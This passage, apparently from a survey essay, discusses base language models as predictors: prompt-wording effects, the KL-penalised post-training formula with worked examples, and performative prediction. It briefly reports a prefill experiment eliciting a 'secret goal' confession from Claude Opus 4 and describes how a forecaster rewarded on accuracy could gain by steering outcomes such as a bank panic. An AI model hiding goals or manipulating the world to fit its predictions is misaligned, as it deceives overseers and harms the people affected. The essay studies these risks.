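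Wording is another problem. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) asked Google's 2022 model PaLM how important religion was in its life, then how unimportant it was, and the answers depended on the phrasing. Johnson's method therefore averages over several paraphrases, corrects for the model's general preference for certain answer words, and compares the whole distribution of its answers with each country's distribution.

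*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that simple classifiers can detect moral categories in models' internal activity. It also cites work on "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. We would expect both findings from a good predictor, because it needs to represent people's values to predict their writing. The findings are therefore better evidence about what a model represents than about how it behaves.

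### How the base model survives post-training

When post-training combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model, one can calculate how much of the base model remains. Let π₀(y) be the base model's probability for a complete answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

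where E is the average under π and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The best distribution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can rewrite the quantity being maximised as β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π*.

Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, β is 1, and raters give the second answer one extra unit of reward. The second answer's weight rises to 0.2 × e, or 0.544, and its new probability is 0.544 ÷ (0.8 + 0.544), or 0.40. The answer raters like less is still more probable. The table shows how the result depends on the extra reward divided by β and on the base model's original probabilities.

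| Extra reward divided by β | New probability if the base probability was 0.2 | New probability if it was 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) more cautiously calls the reward term a "pseudo-likelihood". The caution is justified because a reward usually records what somebody preferred, so using it to revise the prior need not bring the model closer to the truth.

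The base model matters most when two answers earn the same reward. The ideal post-trained model then keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. Suppose raters like American and British examples equally well, and the base model uses American ones nine times as often. The ideal post-trained model will too, although nobody involved in post-training chose this.

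A strong enough reward can overcome almost any prior. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β is zero, the objective does not refer to the base model. Even then, training starts from the base model's parameters and can reward only the answers it samples. An answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples.

Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's response with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". This goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and the researchers think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged the answer. The result shows that characters in the pretraining corpus remain available after post-training. It is poor evidence that the model had such a goal, because the opening invited a confession.

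### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even a predictor with no preferences can affect the world once people act on its predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (*Performative Prediction*, 2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. They call it performatively stable if it is calibrated to the outcomes that follow when people act on it, rather than past outcomes.

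Suppose a widely trusted model publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.1. If it is 50% or higher, many depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both be accurate, each with an average loss of 0.325 nats. The model therefore can't be made to choose between them on accuracy alone, but the choice largely determines whether the bank survives.

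In other cases the worse outcome is easier to predict accurately. If a panic made failure 99% likely, a forecast of 0.99 would have an average loss of only 0.056 nats. A system rewarded for how accurate its forecast was after publication would then earn more reward by causing the panic. In a later review with the same short title, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, which fits predictions to the world, from steering, which changes the world to fit the predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that steering is sometimes the purpose, as when doctors predict an illness to prevent it.

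A good record can't show that a forecaster had no influence on the outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from those outcomes. A stable prediction can still have a high loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the usual methods settle on the stable prediction with the highest average loss.

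Pretraining doesn't reward a model for influencing its data, because the corpus is already fixed and no prediction can change it. But once people use the model, its output can enter later corpora. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, its use changes the data, and they fit the next model to the changed data. Suppose human writers use one of two phrases 60% of the time, and a popular assistant always uses the more common one. If the assistant writes 30% of the next corpus, the phrase's share rises to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1, or 72%. If the assistant instead chose phrases in proportion to their probabilities, the share would stay at 60%. A setting that developers chose for convenience would therefore change the language that the next model learns.

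### Using a base model's numbers

A base model is best treated as a predictor of a specified corpus. It is value-laden in how it is made and what it contains, but there is little evidence so far that it favours some outcomes over others. How much those values matter depends on what people use the model for.

A researcher could use a base model's estimate as a prior and then update it on new evidence. This is reasonable if the researcher has tested such estimates against known outcomes and checks whether a different prior would change the conclusion. The new evidence must also be absent from the model's training corpus. Suppose a drug has a prior probability of 0.2 of working, and a trial multiplies the odds by 4, raising the probability to 0.5. If the corpus had included the trial's results, the model's estimate might already be 0.5, and counting the trial again would raise it to 0.8.

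A base model is much less suitable as a measure of opinion. Its probabilities reflect how much people wrote, which texts developers kept and how the researcher worded the question. They can suggest what a body of writing contains, and historians may have nothing better for studying people who can no longer answer surveys. Before using them to estimate what a living population thinks, a researcher would have to compare them with a survey of that population.

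For safety training, a base model doesn't need to be neutral. Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction is a simple enough objective for a model to learn faithfully, and that this makes predictors the easiest kind of model to align. But developers need to know which behaviours the base model makes probable, because the penalty formula preserves them wherever the reward doesn't favour one behaviour over another. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, and results from Tice and colleagues support this. Adding them makes the model more value-laden in how it is made and in its content, and may be a good idea for that reason.

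| Use | Facts that should accompany the numbers |
|---|---|
| Prior | The last date of the text, any known leaks of later text, and whether the corpus contains the evidence that the user plans to add |
| Measure of opinion | The sources and their mixture weights, the languages and places they cover, what the filters removed, and the exact wording of the prompts |
| Starting point for safety training | How the corpus portrays AI, how much of it language models wrote, the order of the training stages, and the base model's results on the same safety tests as the finished assistant |

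Anyone using the probabilities also needs to know the model's version and vocabulary, and whether the probabilities come from before or after post-training. Some developers go further and declare a position. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention Te Hiku Media's language models for Māori, whose corpus is under a licence that lets the Māori-speaking community govern it. Commercial developers seldom publish audits of their base models, and most platforms tell their models to conceal their standing instructions. People can still use a closed model's forecasts where they can check them against outcomes, but they can't check its account of what people think in the same way because they don't know whose writing it learned from.
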